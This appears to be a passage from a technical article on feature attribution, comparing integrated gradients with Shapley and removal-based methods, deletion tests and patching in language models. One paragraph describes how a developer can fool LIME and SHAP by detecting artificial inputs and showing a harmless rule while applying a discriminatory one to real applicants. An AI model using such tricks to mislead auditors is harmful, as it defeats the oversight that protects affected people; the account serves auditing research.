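Sarpong and Commey propose that studies report the baseline along with the other assumptions behind an attribution. It would also help to report the model's output at the baseline and to repeat the calculation with a second plausible baseline. For example, a lender who tells an applicant "Your debt lowered your score by 15 points" leaves out the comparison. If the lender adds "compared with the average applicant, who scores 60", the applicant knows which comparison was made and can ask for a different one.

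## The artificial inputs each method relies on

Even with a well-chosen baseline, both families of methods run the model on artificial inputs. Integrated gradients uses blends, in which every feature has moved the same fraction of the way from its baseline value to its actual value. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is black, each blend is a dimmed copy of the photograph. Removal-based methods use hybrid inputs, such as the same photograph with some patches blacked out. Both blends and hybrids can be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the model may not respond to them sensibly.

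In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that the Shapley calculation uses hybrid inputs, which combine values from the input and the baseline in ways that may never have appeared in the network's training data. They speculated that these hybrids could distort the attributions.

Which kind of artificial input is more realistic depends on the data. Suppose a 60-year-old loan applicant has 35 years of credit history, and the baseline is a 25-year-old with three years. One hybrid is a 25-year-old with 35 years of credit history, which is impossible. The blend halfway between the two people is about 42 and has 19 years of history, which is ordinary. But if only one of the two people owns a home, the halfway blend has a home-ownership value between yes and no, which no real applicant could have, while every hybrid has one or the other. In general, blends of realistic inputs stay realistic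 if the realistic inputs form a convex region, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, while hybrids stay realistic if the features can vary independently.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, define a function that can illustrate the danger of hybrids:

- x1 + 3 × x2 if both features are at most 1
- 3 × x1 + x2 if both features are above 1
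- 0 otherwise

With baseline (0, 0) and input (4, 4), the output rises from 0 to 16. Integrated gradients attributes 10 to x1 and 6 to x2. Baseline Shapley gives 8 to each, because the output is 0 at both hybrids, (4, 0) and (0, 4). If the two features are almost equal in all real data, like readings from two thermometers in the same room, the training data contains nothing like (4, 0), and a network could just as well return 100 there. Baseline Shapley would then give 58 and −42, even though the model's outputs on real data are unchanged. Integrated gradients would still give 10 and 6, because every blend of the baseline and input has x1 = x2.

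Integrated gradients has the opposite weakness when real data lies only at the corners, because its attributions depend on how the model behaves between them. In an earlier example, adding 6 × x1 × (1 − x1) × x2 to the model x1 × x2 changed the attributions from 0.5 and 0.5 to −0.5 and 1.5. If both features are yes-or-no answers, recorded as 1 and 0, the added term is zero for every possible applicant.

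### How networks respond to hybrid inputs

There is good evidence that hybrid photographs distort a model's predictions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. When they removed half of each image at random, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the network was classifying the pattern of black squares.

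Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, so lost information doesn't explain the rapid change. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the predicted classes had little to do with the original ones.

The bias severely affected explanations. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different colours for the removed patches, the top-ranked patches agreed between colours barely more than random rankings would. They also removed the top-ranked patches to see how soon the prediction changed, and LIME's ranking for the network did no better than a random one. This test also blacks out patches, so the same bias affects it.

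*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) also gives a medical example of the problem. A network correctly labels a brain scan as showing a tumour. Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

These experiments confirm that hybrids can produce artifacts, but they don't test whether blends are better. Indirect evidence suggests that, for photographs, a network's outputs are more reliable on blends. In an example from *Guided Integrated Gradients*, almost all of the change in output occurred before the photograph reached 30% of its brightness, so the network already recognised a very dim image. But integrated gradients uses slopes rather than outputs, and slopes can be erratic even where the output is correct.

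How artificial an input is also depends on how many features are removed. Occlusion with small patches produces images close to the original photograph, while LIME and the Shapley value also use images with half or more of their content missing.

### Hiding what a model does

A model can behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use this to conceal a model's use of race or gender. They cite *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, a 2020 paper by Slack and colleagues. The developer adds a detector that recognises hybrid inputs, so that the model applies a discriminatory rule to real applicants and a harmless rule to anything the detector flags. LIME and SHAP mostly run the model on flagged inputs, so their explanations mainly describe the harmless rule.

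Blends can be abused in a similar way. The term 6 × x1 × (1 − x1) × x2 needs no detector, and a developer could choose its size to move credit from one yes-or-no feature to another without changing any decision. Myana and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani and others showing that, even without a change to the model, imperceptible changes to an image can drastically alter gradient-based explanations while the prediction stays the same. An auditor who distrusts the developer therefore can't solve the problem by switching from SHAP to integrated gradients.

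### Why integrated gradients produces speckle

Heatmaps from integrated gradients often have bright specks scattered over irrelevant background. At any point on the line from the baseline to the input, the output's rate of change is the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's slope times the total distance it travels. Where the output is flat, this sum is near zero, but its terms can be large. Suppose two pixels each rise by 1 along the line and have slopes of 5 and −5 over the last 70% of it. Their effects on the output cancel over that stretch, but one pixel's attribution rises by 3.5 and the other's falls by 3.5.

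*Guided Integrated Gradients* found that an image classifier's gradient can stay large where its output barely changes. In its example, this happened over the last 70% of the path from the baseline to the input. The gradients at different points on the path were correlated, so the same irrelevant pixels kept gaining or losing credit. Random gradients would tend to cancel over many steps.

The speckle can therefore be an accurate record of the network's slopes at inputs that few people care about, rather than a numerical error. Taking more steps may not remove it, and the completeness check cannot detect it.

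The flat stretch is one possible source, and the early part of the path is another. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) found that, averaged over 100 photographs, integrated gradients accumulated most of its absolute attribution early on the path, while the blends were still far from the explained image.

Yang and colleagues object to this influence from distant inputs. At (1.5, 1.5), their function is locally 3 × x1 + x2, but integrated gradients gives 2.5 to x1 and 3.5 to x2 because the two slopes are swapped for most of the path. They call this misleading and propose using many baselines from the input's neighbourhood. They group training images by the network's outputs and draw the baselines from the explained image's group.

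However, attributions of 2.5 and 3.5 are reasonable when the baseline is (0, 0), since x2 contributed 3 of the first 4 points. Baselines near the input explain a more local change in the output, and if they are too close to the input, the saturation problem returns.

### Paths that depend only on the image

Other researchers keep the baseline and change the path. Attributions along any path satisfy completeness, and they also satisfy linearity if the path doesn't depend on the model. But a single monotone path that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance has to be straight. A curved path therefore violates at least one of these axioms, reverses the direction of some features along the way, or depends on the model.

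Blur integrated gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. Each pixel's value along the path depends on its neighbours, so two pixels that start and end equally bright can change at different rates, which breaks symmetry. The method also fixes the baseline, so a user can only compare the image with its own blur.

**Manifold methods** are designed to keep every intermediate image realistic by using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs images from them. Enhanced integrated gradients (EIG) follows a straight line between the codes of the baseline and the input. Manifold integrated gradients (MIG) follows a geodesic, the shortest route in a curved space. The resulting pixel paths need not preserve symmetry, and completeness holds for the explained image only if the decoder reproduces it exactly.

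**Spectral integrated gradients** uses singular value decomposition, which splits the difference between the image and the baseline into simple patterns. It adds the strongest patterns first, so large shapes usually appear before fine texture. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* proves a form of symmetry, but only for flips and quarter turns of the whole image.

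Symmetry between individual pixels can fail. For example, suppose the baseline is black and the image has four pixels, with values 2 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row. After the method adds the first pattern, the top-right pixel is at 1.17 and the bottom-right pixel is at 0.72, although both start at 0 and end at 1. The top-right pixel has also exceeded its final value, so the path is not monotone.

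The same paper compares these methods on ImageNet with the DiffID score, where higher is better:

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| EIG | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.191 |
| MIG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

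The manifold methods use more realistic blends but score about the same as the straight line, which suggests that unrealistic blends are not the main problem. The result is not conclusive, because the manifold paths still started from a black image, which is unlike a photograph.

Blur integrated gradients scores much higher, but it started from a blurred image, while the other methods in the table started from a black one. The gap may therefore reflect the different baseline as well as the different path.

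### Paths that depend on the model

Guided integrated gradients chooses its path by looking at the network's slopes:

1. Calculate the slope for every pixel that has not yet reached its final value.
2. Select the 10% of these pixels with the smallest absolute slopes.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values.
4. Repeat until the image is complete.

Pixels with steep slopes wait, which keeps the path away from large gradients where possible. The method keeps completeness, like any path method, but loses linearity because its path depends on the model. *Guided Integrated Gradients* leaves this property for further study, but a small example settles it. Take the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), and always move the feature with the smaller absolute slope:

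| Model | Guided integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| x1 × x2 + 2 × x1 | 3 and 0 | 2.5 and 0.5 |
| 3 × x2 | 0 and 3 | 0 and 3 |
| Sum of the two models | 2 and 4 | 2.5 and 3.5 |

In the first model, the slopes at the baseline are 2 and 0, so x2 moves first. It has no effect while x1 is 0, so x1 gets all 3 points. In the sum, the slopes are 2 and 3, so x1 moves first and gets 2, and x2 gets the remaining 4. Adding the first two rows would give 3 and 3, so linearity fails, although completeness holds in every row. The loss of linearity matters when explaining an average of several networks from their separate explanations, but much less when explaining one network.

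The results vary with the type of image. One test measured how well the attributions separated the regions that people had marked from the rest of the image, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an Inception network on ImageNet, the guided path raised the score from 0.655 to 0.712. On 165 retinal photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease, it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619, which is below the 0.643 scored by a simple edge detector that ignores the network.

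Making the path return to the straight line at 20 evenly spaced points raised the retinal score to 0.863. One reason may be that the unrestricted path produces images much like hybrids, with some pixels at their final values and others still black. *Guided Integrated Gradients* recommends staying near the line to avoid inputs that are too far outside the data distribution.

Later tests were less favourable to guided integrated gradients. Myana and colleagues compared the highlighted pixels with object outlines on six networks, and on all six the pixels from the guided method overlapped less with the objects than those from ordinary integrated gradients.

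### Reweighting the straight line

Two proposals from 2026 keep the straight line but weight its points differently. Path-sampled integrated gradients, described earlier, weights the slope at position α by α. It keeps linearity but gives up ordinary completeness. Kamalov and colleagues added artificial noise to the gradients of three functions, each of three variables, and confirmed that the method reduced the noise variance to a third.

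For image classifiers, this weighting may favour the wrong part of the path. If the output rises steadily until α = 0.3 and is then flat, the attributions add up to only 15% of the rise. The signal shrinks much more than the noise, whose standard deviation falls only to 58% of its former size.

Entropy-regularised integrated gradients, from Myana and colleagues, calculates how much the output changes at each step and divides that change among the pixels. A pixel with slope gᵢ gets a share proportional to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where the temperature τ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. The shares add up to 1, which preserves completeness.

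The method violates the dummy axiom because a pixel with a slope of zero still gets a share of the attribution. For the model f(x1, x2) = x1, with baseline (0, 0), input (1, 1) and the recommended temperature of 3, x1 gets 0.58 and x2 gets 0.42, although the output doesn't depend on x2. The method also violates linearity, since doubling the model's output raises x1's attribution from 0.58 to 1.58 instead of doubling it.

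In exchange, the heatmaps become more stable. When Myana and colleagues made small random changes to photographs, the largest change in the attributions for ResNet101 was about 8,000 times smaller than with ordinary integrated gradients. Much of this gap comes from differences in the size of the attributions, and a measure that adjusts for size shows a 28-fold improvement. A very high temperature also makes the maps stable, but it does so by giving every pixel the same credit, which discards information. At the chosen temperature the maps remain informative, and their average overlap with objects was 0.16, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary method.

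### Better ways to remove features

Removal-based methods can make their inputs look more like real photographs with inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content. But the new content depends on what remains, so inpainting approximates conditional removal and shares its drawbacks. If a method removes one of a dog's eyes, the generative model may paint in another. The classifier's output then hardly changes, so the eye appears unimportant even if the classifier relies on it. Sridhar and colleagues also warn that complex replacements can introduce their own artifacts.

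Another fix is to use a model that accepts missing features. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes each as a separate token, so it can run with some patches left out. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer, ViT-S, usually kept its prediction when they dropped large parts of the image. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. In the removal test, LIME's ranking outperformed a random ranking for ViT-S but not for ResNet-50.

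Convolutional networks need training to cope with missing parts of an image. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches removed, its predictions changed much less often. But the explanations then describe the retrained network, which may use different features from the original. Training a surrogate leaves the original model unchanged, but the explanations are only as good as the surrogate's imitation of it.

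Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that takes less computation than retraining. It leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear adjustment to its class scores, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the complete inputs. Across eight medical datasets, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, although retraining worked best on the brain scans. XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree program, has built-in support for missing values, but this made the bias worse on two of the datasets.

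Their measure of bias compares only how often the model predicts each class with and without masking. If half the scans show tumours, a model that swapped "tumour" and "healthy" on every masked scan would have no bias by this measure. MCal also improved accuracy on masked inputs, so it did more than correct the frequencies. But it is trained to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour, which could make important regions look less important than they are.

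### Revealing features gradually

Murphy and Shrestha propose Reveal-IG, which combines ideas from both families. It starts with a broad range of possible values for each feature and gradually narrows the range around the actual value. At each stage, it averages the model's output over random draws from these ranges. It then integrates the slopes of this average output to get the attributions.

The two older methods fit the same description. For a feature with a baseline value of 0 and an actual value of 2, the difference lies in what "half revealed" means:

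| Method | Half-revealed feature | Average of its square |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0 or 2, with equal probability | 2 |
| Reveal-IG with a bell curve centred on 1 | A random value near 1 | 1 plus the variance |

The Baseline Shapley row follows from Owen's construction, in which the probability of keeping each feature rises from 0 to 1. The last column shows why the methods disagree on x1² × x2. A simplified version of Reveal-IG gives a different answer for this function at the input (2, 3). If the averages of x1 and x2 rise steadily from 0 to 2 and 3, while the variance of x1 falls steadily from 1 to 0, the attributions are 6.5 for x1 and 5.5 for x2. If the variance starts at 2 instead, they are 5 and 7. The choice of starting variance can therefore affect the result as much as the choice of baseline does.

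Murphy and Shrestha also connect their method to SHAP by revealing each feature in k steps and averaging over the possible orders. One step gives SHAP, and more steps bring the result closer to Reveal-IG. This resembles the earlier result that cutting features into smaller steps turns Baseline Shapley into integrated gradients.

For ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Reveal-IG was best at identifying pixels that supported the predicted class. It scored 0.234 in a test that adds and removes these pixels, compared with 0.104 for guided integrated gradients and 0.076 for ordinary integrated gradients. When the test ignored the signs of the attributions, blur integrated gradients scored slightly higher than Reveal-IG (0.199 against 0.196). On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP was better at predicting which features would raise or lower the output, but Reveal-IG's attributions were more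 stable under small changes to the input.

Reveal-IG has a weaker form of completeness. For images, it stops while a little noise remains, so the attributions explain the average output for slightly noisy copies of the photograph rather than for the photograph itself. Reveal-IG takes about seven times as long as integrated gradients on ResNet-50.

Its inputs are still artificial. For images, it draws each pixel independently, so the early inputs look like television static. For tables, it combines values from different rows, so it can produce a 25-year-old with 35 years of credit history.

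## Removal as the test of an attribution

Reveal-IG and spectral integrated gradients got their high scores in tests that add or remove pixels in order of attribution. The most popular of these tests, deletion and insertion, measure the effect of removing features to evaluate every attribution, including those from integrated gradients, a method that doesn't remove features.

### Deletion and insertion

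A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a reference value and record the model's output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, record the output again, and continue until every feature has its reference value.
4. Add up the recorded outputs.

A low total is good because it means the output fell quickly. Insertion starts from an input of only reference values and restores the original features, again starting with the highest-ranked. For insertion, a high total is good.

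The model 3 × x1 + 2 × x2 + x3 outputs 12 at (1, 2, 5). With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes 3, 4 and 5 to x1, x2 and x3, so the test sets x3 to zero first, then x2, then x1. The outputs are 7, 3 and 0, for a deletion total of 10. The plain gradient ranks the features in the opposite order, which gives outputs of 9, 5 and 0 and a worse total of 14. Integrated gradients also has the better insertion total, 26 against 22.

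Both tests use only the order of the features. Doubling every attribution would leave the scores unchanged, so a good score is no evidence that the sizes of the attributions are right.

The tests are also circular. With fixed reference values, they run the model only on hybrid inputs, the same ones that occlusion and Baseline Shapley use. No method can lower the output more than occlusion in the first step of a deletion test, because occlusion's top feature is the one whose removal lowers the output most. Integrated gradients depends on slopes at blends of the baseline and the input, where the tests never run the model.

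The model 6 × x1² × x2 + x2 has an output of 7 at (1, 1). With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes 4 to x1 and 3 to x2, while Baseline Shapley attributes 3 to x1 and 4 to x2. Removing only x1 leaves an output of 1, and removing only x2 leaves 0. The deletion test removes the feature with the larger attribution first, which is x1 for integrated gradients and x2 for Baseline Shapley. The deletion total, the sum of the outputs after each removal, is 1 for integrated gradients and 0 for Baseline Shapley.

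Integrated gradients gives x1 more credit because of its exponent, but the exponent has no effect on the test, since x1² and x1 are equal when x1 is 0 or 1. The worse score is therefore not evidence of a mistake in the method. A deletion score is useful for measuring how well a ranking predicts the effects of removal, but it doesn't show whether removal is the right thing to measure.

### An early comparison of baselines

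*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) used a form of deletion for the comparison mentioned earlier, in which baselines of uniform noise and training images beat most others. It replaced the top-ranked pixels of each photograph, once with average values and once with pixels from a blurred copy, and plotted how far the correct class's logit fell.

The blurred baseline did as well as those two when the test removed pixels by blurring them. This suggests that a method gains an advantage when its baseline matches the test's replacement values. The article raises the possibility that the noise baseline would likewise improve if the test replaced pixels with noise, but does not test it.

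Removing pixels one by one has another weakness, because a pixel's neighbours reveal much of its original value. The article therefore also reports a test that removes a whole box around the centre of mass of each heatmap. In this test, all the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than a heatmap of random noise. This is probably because photographers tend to put the object in the middle of the image, and a random heatmap also has its centre of mass near the middle.

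The article repeats a more general objection from Hooker and colleagues, that the output may fall because the altered image looks strange and not because the missing pixels were informative. It replies that integrated gradients also relies on artificial images, which is true but doesn't make the removal test more reliable.

### How the replacement changes the winner

*Back to the Baseline* examined the choice of replacement values on a much larger scale. It scored more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on over 2,000 photographs, using a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. It repeated the scoring with 11 kinds of replacement, including single colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The methods' ranking depended heavily on the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a replacement that suits it.

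Insertion ranked methods more stably than deletion across 14,000 explanations. At each step, *Back to the Baseline* measured how far the altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to it. Insertion starts from an image with no original content, so it mainly rewards methods that quickly make the image recognisable again. Its stable ranking may therefore reflect how the network handles images unlike those it was trained on.

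A further test used a vision transformer, nine replacements and 6,000 explanations. Insertion was less stable than before, and deletion was just as unreliable. Blücher and colleagues had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this did not remove the dependence on the choice of replacement either.

The same problem appears in linear models, where *Back to the Baseline* works out the best ranking exactly. If removing a feature sets it to zero, the best ranking orders features by coefficient times value. Gradient times input, occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all produce this order. If removal instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the paper concludes that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best. The change in output then depends on the feature's coefficient but not on its original value.

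But this second result has a sign error. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a feature with a positive coefficient raises the output. Starting with the largest coefficients then produces the highest deletion total, which is the worst. The plain gradient would be best if removal subtracted the noise. The table shows the average deletion totals for the earlier model, 3 × x1 + 2 × x2 + x3 at (1, 2, 5):

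| Effect of removal | Ranked by coefficient × value | Ranked by coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The feature becomes zero | 7 + 3 + 0 = 10 | 9 + 5 + 0 = 14 |
| The feature falls by 0.5 on average | 11.5 + 10.5 + 9 = 31 | 10.5 + 9.5 + 9 = 29 |
| The feature rises by 0.5 on average | 12.5 + 13.5 + 15 = 41 | 13.5 + 14.5 + 15 = 43 |

The paper's main conclusion still holds after the correction, because the best method still changes with the replacement. The argument also applies to any fixed replacement value. On a linear model, the best ranking then orders features by the coefficient times the difference between the feature and its replacement, which is the attribution integrated gradients gives when its baseline equals the replacement. Two people who use integrated gradients with different baselines can therefore each win a deletion test by matching the replacement values to their own baseline.

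### A replacement designed for the network

*Back to the Baseline* argues that a good replacement should remove information without making the image unfamiliar to the network. None of the 11 replacements did both. The replacements that lowered the logits most also moved the images furthest from the training data, and the network confidently assigned a class to many of the images made up only of replacement values.

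Filling the gap with a generative model doesn't solve the problem, because the model can restore what the test removes, like the dog's eye in the earlier example. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, an attribution that correctly ranks the snow first gets a poor score if the model restores the snow. For this reason, *Back to the Baseline* calls for a replacement that doesn't depend on the photograph.

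The paper argues that the replacement should depend on the network, since an image that looks empty to a person may not be empty for the network. It proposes constructing an image that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the final layer's output depends almost entirely on its bias terms. To keep the image fairly natural, the procedure fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and changes only the phases. The resulting images look very different for different networks.

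This replacement balanced removing information and staying close to the training data better than the other 11, partly because of how it is constructed. Its near-zero activations guarantee low logits and limit the measured distance to the training data, because the nearest training image can be no further away than the size of that image's own activations. *Back to the Baseline* does not report how attribution methods rank with the new replacement, so it offers a promising way to run the test but no new result on integrated gradients.

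### Tests that retrain or scramble the network

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar kinds of images. They remove the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered data, and measure how much accuracy drops. Because the new network was trained on altered images, a drop in accuracy is better evidence that the missing pixels were informative.

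The main objection to ROAR is that it evaluates a retrained network instead of the one being explained. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution ranks the first feature highest, but when that feature is removed, the retrained network learns to use the second and loses little accuracy. ROAR would then give a poor score to a correct explanation. Retraining several networks also takes a lot of computing time.

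In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed the simpler check of replacing the network's trained weights with random ones. If the heatmap stays the same, it probably reflects the image more than anything the network has learned. The check involves no removal, so it treats both families alike.

However, a method can fail this check without being flawed. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* scattered noise over images of handwritten digits and let the brightness of the noise encode the correct digit. Expected gradients then gave similar heatmaps for a network with over 99% accuracy and for an untrained one. The article designed the data to produce this result, which is less likely with ordinary images. Passing the check is also only weak evidence for a method, since a heatmap can change with the weights and still be wrong.

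### Patching inside a language model

Researchers who study how language models work internally usually want to know the effect of removal, and they use integrated gradients as a quick way to estimate it. Comparing the estimate with the effect of actual removal is therefore not circular, and the comparison can show that the estimate is wrong.

Most language models are transformers, which consist mainly of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between words, and MLPs process the information at each word. Researchers look for a circuit, which is a small set of these components and their connections that is enough to produce a particular behaviour.

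The standard tool is activation patching, a form of ablation. It needs two similar prompts with different answers, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the second prompt, called the corrupted one, and store the activity of every component.
2. Run the model on the first prompt, called the clean one, and record how strongly it prefers "are" to "is".
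3. Run the clean prompt again, but give one component its stored activity from the corrupted prompt.
4. Record how much the preference changes.

This is occlusion applied to an internal component, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. As with other baselines, the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the result means. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that must choose between two names in a sentence. If the corrupted prompt swaps in a random name, the experiment is about preferring the right name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

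Patching is slow because each component or connection needs its own run. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, already has 32,491 connections. In 2023 Neel Nanda popularised a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation:

estimated effect = (a' − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the component's activity on the clean prompt, a' is its activity on the corrupted prompt, and m is the model's preference for the correct answer. The slope comes from the clean run. For a connection between two components, the formula uses the change in the first component's output and the slope with respect to the second one's input.

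The estimates from attribution patching can be poor. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects of patching connections and were on average about twice as large as those effects. Even so, the circuits found with them compared well with those from a slower automated search.

### Why integrating helps, and when it doesn't

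A single slope fails when the output has levelled off, just as the plain gradient does on inputs. This failure is certain for some outputs, such as the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and their original values, which researchers often use to measure the effect of patching. This distance is at its minimum of zero before any patching, so its slope there is zero for every component.

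Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging slopes between the clean and corrupted states. If only one component moves from a to a' while everything else keeps its clean value, completeness makes its attribution exactly equal to the effect of patching it. But this needs several gradient calculations for each component, so it is slower than patching the component directly.

Two faster versions change many components at once. One blends the activities of all the components in a layer and handles the layers one at a time. The other blends the two prompts' embeddings, so the whole network changes together. This second version multiplies each component's average slope by the full change in its activity. Both can introduce errors of their own when components interact.

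The table shows this for two small networks from the earlier discussion of conductance. The clean input is x = 1 and the corrupted input is x = 0:

| Calculation | Output is the smaller of y and 1, with y = 2x | Output is y1 × y2, with y1 = x² and y2 = x |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | −1 | −1 and −1 |
| One slope at the clean input | 0 | −1 and −1 |
| Blended activities, whole layer together | −1 | −1/2 and −1/2 |
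| Blended inputs | −1 | −1/2 and −1/3 |

In the first network, the single slope misses the effect completely, while both integrated versions detect it. In the second, the single slope is exact because the output is linear in each component when the other is fixed. The integrated versions give values that are too small because they reduce both components together. Integrating therefore corrects for saturation but can distort interactions, and experiments are needed to determine which matters more in a real language model.

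### The first experiments

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced the version with blended inputs, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). They compared it with the single-slope method and with real patching on six tasks for GPT-2 small. For each method, they built circuits of different sizes from the connections with the largest scores. They then gave every connection outside the circuit its corrupted activity and measured the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's original performance that remained.

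| Task for the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the person to whom John gives something | Both estimates level off near 0.6, while real patching quickly passes 0.8 |
| Choose "he" or "she" after a profession | Both estimates pass 0.8 but trail real patching in circuits of up to 500 connections |
| Give an end year later than the start year | EAP-IG leads the single slope by about 0.1 in small circuits |
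| Name the country of a capital city | EAP-IG leads by at least 0.2 |
| Match a verb to a singular or plural subject | The single slope's circuits fail completely until they have 1,000 connections |
| Name the category of an object | EAP-IG leads by a wide and growing margin |

The circuit for the verb task could not work without the connection from the word embeddings to the first MLP. The single-slope method missed this connection, but EAP-IG gave it a high score. EAP-IG also did better on two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, wherever the methods differed clearly, although Hanna and colleagues used only 100 examples per task for these models and did not run real patching.

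The evidence is mixed on whether more accurate estimates of patching effects explain EAP-IG's results. On every task, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true effects, and the single-slope scores had a lower correlation. But EAP-IG's total error was not consistently smaller, and the difference between the methods was tiny compared with the errors. The single-slope method's ranking of all connections was also closer to the true one, though EAP-IG did better among roughly the top 50, which matter most for a circuit.

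The path itself also seems to matter little. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 steps for inputs, but Hanna and colleagues used five, and three would have been enough. They also tried averaging only the slopes at the clean and corrupted prompts, and EAP-IG beat this average only on the verb task. Most of the benefit may therefore come from using slopes away from the clean prompt rather than from computing the integral accurately.

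Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used blended activities to estimate the effects of much smaller components. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into features that people can often interpret, on Pythia-70M. They then compared estimated and true effects on 30 prompts in which a verb had to agree with a distant subject. Estimates from a single slope were usually accurate, but they were too low for the first MLP and the early layers. Averaging over ten steps much improved the estimates there.

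With these estimates, Marks and colleagues found circuits of fewer than 100 features that explained most of the model's performance on the verb tasks, whereas circuits of individual neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half. They also repaired a classifier by removing features, using the estimates only to help identify which ones to remove. The classifier had been trained to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They estimated which features influenced its answers, had a person pick out the ones related to gender, and removed them. On balanced data, accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 62% to 88.5%.

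### When the estimate beats the real thing

The two studies used different tasks and measures, which made it hard to compare methods. Mueller and colleagues therefore built a common benchmark with four tasks and language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They measured the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes by calculating how far the circuits' behaviour was, on average, from the full model's. A score of 0 is perfect. They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, to check directly whether each method found the right connections. On this test, a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is expected by chance.

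| Method | Names task, GPT-2 small | Names task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Real patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Single slope | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Blended inputs (EAP-IG) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Blended activities | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

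EAP-IG performed best on average across the benchmark, but not on every task. On difficult science questions with Llama-3.1 8B, the single slope scored 0.18, EAP-IG 0.22 and blended activities 0.37.

Surprisingly, real patching did badly outside GPT-2 small, even though the other methods are supposed to approximate it. One possible reason is that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it was so slow. More fundamentally, they note that patching connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together, as they do in the faithfulness test.

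Backup components illustrate this problem. Suppose the output is the smaller of a + b and 1, where a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching either component alone changes nothing, just as occlusion gives zero to a job and a deposit when either is enough for a loan. The slope at the clean prompt is also zero. Integrated gradients, which blends both components from their clean to their corrupted values, gives each −1/2, so it is the only one of the three methods that identifies the pair as part of the circuit. Integrated gradients may therefore be a mediocre estimate of the effect of removing one component but a better guide to the effect of removing many, because completeness makes the attributions add up to the components' joint effect.

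The benchmark also shows the same matching effect as deletion tests on images. It replaces the activities of connections outside a circuit with their activities from a corrupted prompt, and methods that use corrupted prompts did better than methods that use averages. For the single slope on the names task with GPT-2 small, the score was 0.03 with corrupted prompts and 0.29 with averages (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues expected this, since using corrupted prompts is closer to what the test does.

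### Work since the benchmark

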